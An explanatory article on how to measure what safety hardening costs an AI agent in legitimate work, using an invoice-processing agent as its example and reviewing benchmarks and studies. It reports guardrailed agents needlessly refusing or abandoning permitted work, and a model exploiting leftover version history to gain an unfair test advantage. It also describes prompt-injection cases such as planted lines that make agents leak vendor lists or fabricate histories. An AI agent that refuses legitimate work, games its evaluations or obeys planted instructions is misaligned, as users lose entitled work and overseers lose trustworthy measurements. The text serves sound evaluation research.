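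Because these checks use only records, the company can also run them on old traces. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests agents against written conditions this way, without paying for new runs. Its definition of a trace lists each step's action, tool, output and cost, but has no separate entry for a tool call's arguments. Five of the six checks above need those arguments, so the company has to log them too.

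### Conditions that code cannot check

Hong and colleagues found that ordinary code can enforce 93 of the 126 security and safety rules (74%) in the same three benchmarks. Most needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Rules about tone, invented information, set procedures and common sense were harder to enforce this way.

Rewording a vague rule can make it checkable but also change its meaning. Under one rule in an airline benchmark, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest this could be replaced with a rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would no longer be offered compensation, and the check would still show perfect compliance.

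For conditions that need judgment, the company may have to use a model as the judge, preferably a different model from the agent's. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Switching one of them to another model made their failures less correlated. They did not test judges of invoice reports, but a judge with the same weaknesses as the agent could miss the agent's errors.

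If the company builds an invariant into the payment tool, so that the tool rejects any payment that breaks it, the invariant becomes another hardening measure. Hong and colleagues report that such checks maintained or improved task completion, perhaps because a clear rejection lets the agent try again. But a faulty check in the tool blocks a genuine payment, while the same fault in a test only raises a false alarm. The company would therefore have to test the new check like any other safety change.

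### The agent that does nothing

Suppose a new filter replaces every incoming email with a blank page, so the agent makes no payments, sends no messages and writes no report. It still satisfies five of the six invariants, because a statement about every payment is vacuously true when there are no payments. A hardened agent that does less work will therefore tend to break fewer prohibitions.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens. ("Safety" has a narrower meaning here than it usually does in AI.) The resolved-invoice condition is the only one of the six that requires progress. Such a condition needs a deadline, because an unfinished task might always be finished later. For the invoice agent, the deadline could be the end of the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of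 LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that gives a run in progress one of three verdicts, idle, active or fail, to allow for duties that the agent has yet to carry out.

The resolved-invoice condition is still too weak, because an agent that puts every invoice in the clerk's queue satisfies all six invariants and saves the company no work. A stronger progress condition would require an invoice to end as paid if it cites an approved, open order and matches that order's vendor and amount. The two kinds of condition catch different reactions to the same filter. An agent that guesses a masked order number wrong breaks the cited-order invariant. A more cautious agent might send every masked invoice to the clerk, which breaks only the new progress condition.

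Song makes this distinction by scoring each run as one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention or correct resolution. An abstention is avoidable if the agent had the evidence and authority it needed. Song limits the rate of avoidable abstentions as well as prohibited actions, so an agent cannot pass by sending everything to a person. A company that tolerates some unnecessary caution can likewise limit how often the progress condition fails, instead of requiring it in every run.

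Such conditions also need exceptions, because an agent cannot, for example, pay an invoice while the payment system is down. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* handles this by pairing a guarantee about the agent with an assumption about its surroundings. In one example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorization information. If that assumption is false, the agent has not broken the contract.

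This creates another way for a contract to pass vacuously. Suppose the company writes that the agent must pay an invoice if the text the agent receives contains an order number. If the filter removes the number, the assumption is false, and the agent meets the contract without paying the invoice, which is the failure the company wanted to detect. The assumption should instead refer to the invoice as the vendor sent it, which hardening cannot change.

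### Contracts with room for error

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines such conditions into a contract, which the AgentAssert software library checks while the agent works. The contract contains preconditions that must hold at the start, hard constraints that the agent must never break, soft constraints that it may break briefly, and recovery actions for returning to compliance. For the invoice agent, paying only against approved orders could be a hard constraint and keeping a polite tone a soft one.

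Because agents vary from run to run, Bhardwaj defines satisfaction as a probability. Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, C_soft(t) the share of soft constraints, and T the last step. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, in runs whose preconditions hold, both of these are true:

- Pr[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p
- Pr[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, the score is back to at least 1 − δ by step min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

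Suppose p is 0.95, δ is 0.1 and k is 3, and the contract has ten soft constraints. The agent must keep all its hard constraints throughout at least 95% of runs. It may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks two, it must get back to at most one within three steps, again in at least 95% of runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that some descriptions wrongly state the soft condition as a rule that the score may never fall by more than δ, which would be much stricter.

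Allowing recovery makes a large difference in long runs. In an example from Bhardwaj, an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, so its chance of complying throughout 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it recovers from 95% of violations, the chance that it corrects every violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. The calculation assumes that violations are independent, which is doubtful when one early misreading affects everything after it.

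The definition alone does not prevent vacuous success, because an idle agent breaks no prohibition. The contract therefore also needs progress conditions, such as "the invoice is resolved." This cannot be a hard constraint, because it is false when the run begins. If it were one of ten soft constraints with δ at 0.1, it could stay false for the entire run without penalty. The company can instead write a hard constraint that if the run has ended, the invoice is resolved.

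Bhardwaj tested contracts on seven models from six vendors, with 420 six-turn conversations about personal finance. In half of them, the prompt included the contract's rules, and the software prompted the model to correct any reply that broke a soft constraint. These additions are a form of hardening, so the experiment resembles a before-and-after test. Average compliance with hard constraints rose from 0.961 to 0.973, and the gain was statistically significant for two models. Average compliance with soft constraints fell from 0.982 to 0.829.

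Bhardwaj argues that the contracts made existing violations visible rather than making the agents worse. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because the same evaluator scored both sets of conversations. If the scoring was the same, the agents with contracts did worse on the soft constraints. If it differed, the two averages are not comparable. A fault in one check is also possible, since the agents with contracts averaged 6.15 soft violations in six turns, and a single constraint that almost always fails would produce about one per turn.

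The scores also depend on what the contract contains. When Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints, GPT-5.2's overall reliability score rose from 0.949 to 0.975, and it was also 0.975 with no constraints. Bhardwaj explains that the removed constraints were counted as perfectly satisfied. A company comparing its original and hardened agents therefore has to test both against the same contract, and should be suspicious if someone dropped a condition between the two tests.

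During the same experiments, the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate conversations. Phrases in the contract, such as "prohibited" and "session termination", had triggered it. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. The test software had recorded the blocked replies as empty. An empty reply breaks no prohibition, so a contract made up only of prohibitions would have counted those conversations as compliant.

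## Regression suites: rerunning tasks with known checks

A regression suite consists of tasks with known results. For example, if a clerk has confirmed that an invoice belongs to a particular order, an agent fails the check if it pays nothing or pays against a different order. Such tasks would have exposed the conversations that Azure's filter blocked.

### Building a suite

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Good sources include bug reports, support requests, and the checks people do by hand before a release. A set this small is enough early in an agent's development, when each change tends to have a large effect. A mature agent needs more tasks because the losses are smaller and harder to detect.

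The company shouldn't pick its invoices at random. Suppose one invoice in fifty has a long order number and comes from a vendor with several open orders of similar size, so that the masking filter can cause a wrong payment. A random sample of 50 invoices then has a 36% chance of containing none of these. Choosing a set number of each kind avoids the problem:

| Kind of invoice | Tasks | Correct result |
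|---|---|---|
| Short order number | 15 | Paid against the cited order |
| Long order number, vendor has one open order | 10 | Paid against the cited order |
| Long order number, vendor has several similar open orders | 10 | Paid against the cited order |
| No valid order, or an amount above the order | 5 | Queued for a clerk |
| Invoices that an earlier version got wrong | 10 | The result a clerk has since confirmed |

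The suite includes the five invoices that the agent should not pay because an agent that pays every invoice would get a perfect score if all of them were payable. Anthropic similarly warns that if testers check only whether an agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

This mix doesn't resemble a normal month, so the overall pass rate is not an estimate of next month's error rate. If the hardened agent fails four of the ten tasks in the third row, and such invoices make up 2% of the total, the company can expect this fault to affect about 0.8% of all invoices, but 40% of those from the vendors concerned.

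Each task needs a result that two experts would reach independently. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, to show that the task is solvable and the checker works.

The reset before each run has to cover the mailbox, vendor records, orders and payment schedule, because data left over from earlier runs can help an agent as well as hinder it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Runs that share a machine can also fail together, for example when the machine runs short of memory, and the tester should not count these as separate failures of the agent.

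After the run, ordinary code compares the payment schedule with the clerk's answer. It checks that there is one payment with the right vendor, amount and order, and that no other payment has changed. It also compares the agent's report with the schedule.

It helps to count blocked runs separately from failed ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator, measuring how often a guardrail wrongly intervenes on 300 safe tasks and how often the agent finishes them. If completion falls by more than the interventions can account for, something else is also reducing it.

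Because results vary by chance, the tester should run each task several times and keep every result. The number of runs depends on how small a loss the company wants to detect.

The company should also withhold part of the suite, perhaps 15 tasks, from the engineers who adjust the filter. Otherwise they might exempt only the order numbers in the suite and leave the fault in place for all the others. Dividing the tasks by vendor works better than by invoice, because invoices from one vendor look alike. A withheld task becomes less useful each time the engineers learn from a failure on it, so the company has to replace some of these tasks now and then.

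Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running the suite on a schedule and after any change to the instructions and add-ons that steer an agent. If a change lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before the team adopts it. The team responsible for a production incident also writes a test for it, which stays in the suite.

### AgentDojo and benign utility

A public benchmark can serve as a ready-made suite. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in Slack, 20 in a travel agency and 16 in online banking. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is close to the invoice agent's job.

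Each task has a utility function, a piece of ordinary code that receives the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after the run. It returns true if the agent completed the task and false if it did not. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
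- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met.

Pairing the user tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attacked runs. For the invoice agent, benign utility would cover the "preserve" inputs, and utility under attack would cover the "change" inputs.

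The researchers tried four defenses on GPT-4o:

- Marking all tool results as data and telling the model to ignore instructions in them.
- Repeating the user's request after each tool call.
- Having the model choose its tools before it reads any outside data.
- Running a separate classifier that stops the agent if it detects an attack.

Many of the defenses raised benign utility, presumably because they emphasized the user's instructions more. The classifier's false positives significantly lowered benign utility.

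Choosing tools in advance cut attack success to 7.5%, but this method fails when the result of one call determines which tool the agent needs next. The invoice agent, for example, may need its message tool only after it finds a price that doesn't match the order. A suite with no mismatched prices would miss this failure.

Government testers have also used the benchmark. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute extended it for a joint exercise in attacking agents, according to the British institute's *AgentDojo* page.

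### Using the original agent's record as the reference

Programmers who inherit old code often have no specification for it. A common solution is to run the existing program, record what it does, and use that record as the reference. The programmer Michael Feathers coined the term "characterization test" for this. If a function returns 42 for the input 3.14, the test requires 42 from then on, even if 42 is wrong.

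The company could do the same by running the original agent on several hundred old invoices and storing the end states. This takes very little of the clerks' time at first. But characterization tests only detect changes in behavior, so someone has to look at each difference and decide which agent was correct. If the original agent paid an invoice against the wrong order, that payment becomes the reference, and a hardened agent that pays against the right order will fail the test.

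The method also depends on repeatable results. Testers normally remove details that change every time, such as timestamps and payment numbers. An agent may also vary the order of its steps, so the company should record several runs of the original agent for each invoice. If all the runs end in the same payment, that payment can be the reference; otherwise, a clerk should choose it.

### What guardrails have cost in recent tests

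*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested permission limits on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of work, such as editing Word documents. Each skill had a list of permissions, and the software blocked actions not on the list. The researchers ran the same kinds of tasks with and without these limits in three agent frameworks, each with a different model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the agent had completed the legitimate task.

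| Framework and model | Success without SkillGuard | Success with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| All three | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

The overall fall of 6.5 percentage points, which Pan and colleagues describe as small, occurred entirely in Codex CLI, where success fell by about 20 points. They suggest that some permission lists may have omitted actions that legitimate work required. Codex CLI's average run time also nearly doubled, from 190 to 365 seconds. The two unchanged rows could also hide losses offset by gains, as the totals in OSGuard did.

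These figures are closer to utility under attack than to benign utility, because the skills contained planted instructions. In one case, the task was to summarize recent changes to a software project, but the folder had no version history. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed a planted instruction to create a history, invented a week of changes and summarized them. With SkillGuard, it reported that it could not do the task. A judge that checked only for a finished summary would have rated the first run higher.

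Hong and colleagues found no average loss from symbolic guardrails, the code-based rule checks they tested on three benchmarks. They gave each agent one attempt per task:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline tasks, GPT-4o | 50 | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench airline tasks, GPT-5 | 50 | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
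| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that had the same result both times and calculates how often chance alone would produce changes at least as lopsided as those observed. For GPT-4o, a net gain of six tasks and a p-value of 0.18 imply that ten tasks went from failure to success and four went the other way. GPT-4o therefore failed 4 of the 18 tasks it had solved without the guardrails. With one run each, these failures may be due to chance, but the 12-point rise alone does not show that they occurred.

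GPT-5's net gain on the airline tasks was one task. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.00 for that gain whether one task changed outcome or twenty-one did. Hong and colleagues caution that their tests may detect only large effects, because a single run of one benchmark cost about $80, which limited repeat runs.

The size of a gain also depends on which agent is the baseline. On MedAgentBench, the 59% score is for an agent with eight specific tools. An agent with the benchmark's original design, which used two general-purpose tools, scored 64%. The guardrails' gain over that agent was only three points and could easily be chance.

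A total also does little to help engineers find the cause of a loss. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. It recommends tests of particular behaviors. The accounts team could report results for each kind of invoice and each invariant. A fall in cited-order checks on long order numbers would then lead an engineer to the filter.

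### What safety training has cost

Averages can be even less informative for safety training, because the same kind of training may affect one model slightly and ruin another. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that tested whether training small open models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no examples of tool calls, would also reduce their harmful tool calls.

Three combinations of model and training method made fewer harmful calls while retaining 94.9% to 99.0% of benign calls. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls fell to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools on benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated the tokens that begin a tool call. These results come from one training run per combination and cover only whether a model makes a call, so a call with the wrong order number could still count as retained.

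The choice of tasks also matters. An earlier study of SecAlign, a method of training models to resist prompt injection, reported negligible loss in performance. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied the method to larger models and found substantial losses, especially on agent tasks. A developer who tested a hardened agent only on general questions could miss such losses.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports both kinds of test for another defense. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same as the original on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. In one suite of agent tasks, its benign utility rose from 25.00% to 43.75%. Those percentages are consistent with 4 and 7 successes on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. A three-task difference in either direction is weak evidence of a real change.

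### Rerunning only what the original solved

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hardens agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Its software reads the model's internal activity at each step. If a classifier flags the step as harmful, the software applies a steering vector to make the model behave more safely. To measure how much the defense impaired benign work, the researchers reran only the benign tasks that each original agent had completed, this time with the defense switched on.

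The hardened agents completed 95.71% of these tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, 91.30% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 93.18% with Gemma-2-9B. The original agents scored 100% because the test included only tasks they had already completed. The apparent loss is 4 to 9 points, but the original agents might also have failed some tasks on a second attempt.

Suppose an agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 50 half the time. It will typically solve 75 on the first run, made up of the 50 reliable tasks and 25 of the others. If a tester reruns only those 75, the same agent will solve all 50 reliable tasks again but only about half of the 25. That is 83%, an apparent loss of 17 points with no change to the agent. In general, if the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the expected share it retains is approximately:

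Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

This equals 100% only if the agent is certain to solve every task that it can solve at all.

The selection also hides gains. In the example, the unchanged agent would solve about half of the 25 excluded tasks on a second attempt. A hardened agent might solve all 25, but the measured result would not change because nobody reran them.

The inflation may be small in the MechSuits experiment. Luo and colleagues turned off random sampling for their original runs, so the model always chose the most likely next token. If they used the same setting for the reruns, the original agents would probably have repeated most of their successes, and most of the measured loss would be real. Rerunning the original agents would have shown how much of the loss was real.

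The remedy is to rerun both agents on all the tasks, including those the original failed, and this applies to the company's own suite too. Anthropic recommends that a regression suite have a pass rate close to 100%, and the easiest way to achieve that is to keep the tasks the original agent has passed. The company can choose tasks this way if it then discards the results it used to choose them and reruns both agents. It should also keep some tasks that the original often fails, because these leave the most room for improvement.

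### The length limit that passed weeks of tests

Even a fair comparison can miss a loss if the suite lacks tasks that would reveal it. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which was a safety change.

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Fixed or reversed |
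|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26: old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Cheaper, faster resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted | April 10 |
| April 16: length limits added to the prompt | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

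Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's use.

The length limits are the closest to a hardening rule, because they were a standing instruction in the prompt that the model received with every task. Anthropic added them because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot. It instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. The company tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen, and released the change alongside the model.

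While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed individual lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. Running the earlier evaluations for more weeks might not have helped, because it was the broader set that exposed the drop. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks behind the 3% figure. A tester who runs many evaluations will find some drops by chance, but chance is less likely to explain a drop in both models.

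Ablation also tests a line together with the rest of the prompt. Anthropic says the length limits did damage in combination with other prompt changes, so testing them in an otherwise empty prompt might have missed the problem. The imaginary company could test its rule about email text the same way, by removing only that line from the hardened agent and rerunning the suite.

Clean resets can make a suite miss bugs. The bug in the second change affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a suite that starts every run in a new session would never trigger it. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use also missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside Anthropic, made it harder to reproduce.

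Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to continue the ablations. It will also release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a soak period of limited use before wider release. More of its staff will use the exact public version.

### Where a fixed suite falls short

If a suite is so easy that both agents pass every task, the tester knows only that the hardening does no visible harm to tasks at that level. The invoice agent, for example, would pass many tasks with masked order numbers because the vendor has only one open order. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review software company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's improvement on longer tasks. Short tests can miss a decline on long tasks in the same way.

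Tasks also go out of date. If the company changes its approval rules, an old task may penalize the agent for following the new ones. Someone has to be responsible for the suite and retire such tasks, with help from the clerks who know the rules.

Checkers can also be faulty. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one checker expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other problems and used less restrictive agent software. A faulty checker can also create a false difference between two agents. For example, a hardened agent with a new instruction to be brief may round its numbers more often and fail a check that the original agent passes. The surest way to find such cases is to read the traces of failed runs.

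The hardest problem is that a suite may not resemble real use. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark designed to test whether defenses are practical in realistic, open-ended tasks, acknowledges that it cannot capture the full diversity of real environments. The first version of AgentDojo did not include users who give an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, but an accounts team might work that way all day. If a vendor switches to longer order numbers next month, the company's fifty old invoices won't show what the filter does to the new numbers.

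## Differential testing: running the original and the hardened agent side by side

A regression suite stays small because a clerk has to confirm the right result for every task in it. In differential testing, the clerk reads only the cases where the original and hardened agents disagree, so the tasks don't need confirmed results. The company can therefore run both agents on whatever invoices arrived this week, including any with a new kind of order number.

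Differential testing comes from work on testing compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's version behaved differently from the rest, that compiler might have a bug. The aim was to save human effort, since computers could run huge numbers of tests and people had to look only at the differences.

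McKeeman's team ran into two problems that agent testers also face. First, two different outputs can both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Second, trivial differences can hide the important ones, so the team printed only a few digits of each decimal number to keep rounding errors out of the results.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google also use the method to compare two versions of the same system, which is closer to comparing an agent before and after hardening. The method works best when the inputs reach whatever has changed. In *DiffTestGen* (2026), a language model writes tests aimed at the changed code, and the tool exposed a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 proposed code changes. The accounts team can aim its inputs too, by adding emails with long digit strings, queries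 to vendors who are not on the approved list, and polite requests that look like instructions.

### The procedure for agents

For the invoice agent, a comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the inputs, mostly ordinary invoices, with a separate group that contains planted attacks.
2. Give every run its own freshly reset copy of the outside systems.
3. Run each version several times on each input, alternating between them, so that a change in the model provider's service affects both.
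4. Normalize the records, which means removing differences that cannot matter.
5. Compare the end states, the tool calls and the final messages separately.
6. Have a person or a model review the disagreements.

Normalization can remove real differences as well as trivial ones. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that the order of fields in a tool's input may be irrelevant, while a changed account number usually matters. Normalization also has to keep missing data distinct from an empty result. In the paper's experiment, the software recorded a default decision whenever it could not read one from the agent's output, so two unreadable outputs could count as agreement.

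| What to compare | What to remove first | A difference worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Payment numbers and timestamps | The payment goes to another order |
| Tool calls | The order of independent lookups | One agent never looks up the purchase order |
| Final message | Wording, by extracting what the message claims | One agent reports a payment and the other reports a query |

The choice of what to compare greatly affects how many cases a tester must review. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent investigated faulty data and decided whether to fix it, quarantine it or pass it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. A tester who compared tool sequences would have needed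 to review about three-quarters of the cases, even though the agent had not changed.

Comparing only decisions would miss differences in the agent's actions. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. In the second task, which involved suspicious transactions, there were three cases where another model called the same tools in the same order on every run but reached different decisions. The accounts team should therefore review every difference in end state, including messages sent to other people, and can use differences in tool calls mainly to find the cause.

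Reviewers should see the original email and the two results, labeled A and B in random order, without knowing which agent produced which. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects the filter to cause problems may judge the hardened agent's result more harshly. If the hardening added rules to the prompt, the tester has to remove those rules from the traces before the review.

### The noise floor

Some disagreements would occur without any hardening. The noise floor is how often an unchanged agent disagrees with itself on the same input. Suppose the original agent handles an invoice correctly with probability p, and its runs are independent. Two runs disagree on success if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse:

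p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, this is 18%. If the hardened agent succeeds with probability q, it disagrees with the original at this rate:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With q = 0.8, the disagreement rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The hardened agent fails twice as often as the original, but the ten-point drop in its success rate raises disagreement by only eight points. A tester who saw only the 26% could not tell whether hardening had caused all of the disagreement or none of it.

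The increase over the noise floor is (p − q)(2p − 1), so it shrinks as the original agent becomes less reliable. If the original succeeds half the time, the increase is zero. The two agents then disagree in 50% of pairs even if the hardened one always fails.

This makes original-against-original runs a necessary control. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), a tool for testing online services, includes this control by sending each request to the new code and to two copies of the old code. It then checks whether the new code disagrees with the old more often than the two old copies disagree with each other. Twitter gives the example of a response that contains a random true-or-false value. In 25% of requests, the two old copies match by chance while the new code differs, which looks like a fault. The tool therefore compares rates over many requests instead of judging each one separately.

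Three runs of each agent give nine original–hardened pairs and three original–original pairs per invoice. Because the pairs overlap, they provide less evidence than the same number of separate comparisons. The tester should also use the same number of runs for both agents when counting how many invoices got the same result every time. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer on every run in 73% of cases with three runs, but in only about 43% with eight.

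The company can use the disagreement rate to decide where to look, but to measure the loss it has to review the disagreements and determine which agent was right. In the example, only the original succeeds in 18% of pairs and only the hardened agent succeeds in 8%, and the difference is the full ten points. In the control, each side succeeds alone in 9% of pairs, so the difference is zero.

A tester can't calculate the noise floor from an average success rate. If every invoice has the same 90% chance of success, two independent runs of the same agent will disagree on success for about 18% of invoices. If the agent always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest, its average is the same, but its runs never disagree on success. Two runs can also differ when both fail, for example by paying against different wrong orders.

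The software and hardware that run the model also affect the noise. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through recorded tasks and let the same model continue. Even with random sampling off, one of the two models departed from its earlier actions in 90% to 96% of restarts, and the other in 50% to 53%. The models differed in size and in the compressed format of their weights, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. A company has to measure the noise on its own setup, and again if the setup changes.

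### Sorting the disagreements

A raw disagreement is not yet good or bad news. Each one belongs in at least one of four categories:

| Category | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Intended safety gain | The original obeys a planted line and forwards the vendor list, while the hardened agent ignores the line |
| Loss of legitimate work | The hardened agent pays against the wrong order, or leaves a payable invoice in the clerk's queue |
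| New unsafe behavior | A permission limit blocks the email tool, and the hardened agent posts the vendor's details in a shared folder instead |
| Harmless variation | Both agents pay correctly, but one looks up the vendor first |

Some runs belong in two categories. If a hardened agent ignores the planted line but also refuses to pay the genuine invoice around it, the tester should record both a safety gain and a loss of legitimate work. If the hardened agent corrects one of the original's mistakes on an ordinary invoice, the tester should record that too, without letting it cancel a loss elsewhere.

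Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, sorted a set of runs in a similar way. From 461 recorded failures of coding agents, they derived 15 conditional rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. The agent receives the rules as extra instructions, and its permissions do not change. They then tested Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 new tasks. Each task combined legitimate steps with one that invited bad behavior, such as an unsafe request or a command that did not exist. The agent did every task three times with the rules and three times without, always starting from a fresh copy of the same project.

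Three reviewers read all 600 traces. They put each of the 300 runs with the rules into one category:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, all legitimate work kept | 100 |
| Safety gain with some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| New unsafe behavior | 6 |
| New unsafe behavior and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules produced 129 safety gains, and 100 of these kept all the legitimate work. The agent left some legitimate work undone in 55 runs (18%). In more than half of those runs, it also avoided something unsafe, so a reviewer who checked only for safety gains would have missed the lost work.

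The totals show much less. The share of runs that completed all the legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, and Dai and Wang found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.199). But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain, so the result does not rule out a serious loss. The reviewers also found 58 runs in which the agent with the rules unnecessarily refused or abandoned legitimate work, and none in which the agent without the rules did so.

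The sorting also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew which agent they were reading because the traces contained the added instructions. Dai and Wang also did not report a reviewer comparison of two runs of the unchanged agent. That agent completed all the legitimate work only 49% of the time, so its noise floor on this measure could have been as high as 50%. Some of the apparent gains and losses may be due to chance, although the reviewers looked in the traces for signs that the rules had caused them. Because every task contained a trap, the experiment does not show how much the rules would disrupt ordinary work.

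### Behavioral fingerprints

Reading traces is slow, so testers have looked for ways to compare them automatically. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj) reduces each trace to a behavioral fingerprint of 14 numbers. These describe how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long and complex its output was, what mix of actions it chose, whether it hit errors and recovered, and how much the run cost.

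A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of the two versions differ by more than chance would explain. The test is Hotelling's T², which extends the common t-test from one average to several at once:

T² = [n_O n_H / (n_O + n_H)] × (f_O − f_H)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_O − f_H)

Here n_O and n_H are the numbers of runs of the original and hardened agents, and f_O and f_H are their average fingerprints. The matrix S records how much each feature normally varies between runs and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot. Bhardwaj first compresses the 14 numbers into a smaller set that keeps at least 95% of the variation.

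Suppose the only feature is the number of tool calls, and the original averages 5 while the hardened agent averages 6, with 20 runs of each. If the standard deviation is 1, T² is 10 × 1² / 1², or 10, well above the threshold of about 4.1 for significance at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is 3, T² is only about 1.1, and the extra call could easily be due to chance.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes with 86% power, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests. Power normally means the chance that a test detects a real fault. The experiment covered four models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and coding). It repeated each comparison 25 times for ten combinations of model and agent. A sequential test, which stops once it has enough evidence, kept the average to about 20 runs per comparison.

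But every agent passed every task throughout the experiment, so the pass/fail tests had no loss of success to detect. The fingerprints detected shifts in token counts, response patterns and step structure. Bhardwaj planted no fault and describes no change to the prompt, tools or model between the two sets of runs. If the agent was the same in both, the 86% is a false-alarm rate. Elsewhere, *AgentAssay* gives the figure as 79% or 80%, and Bhardwaj was still preparing tests with deliberate regressions. The experiment therefore shows that the fingerprints are sensitive, but not that they can detect degradation.

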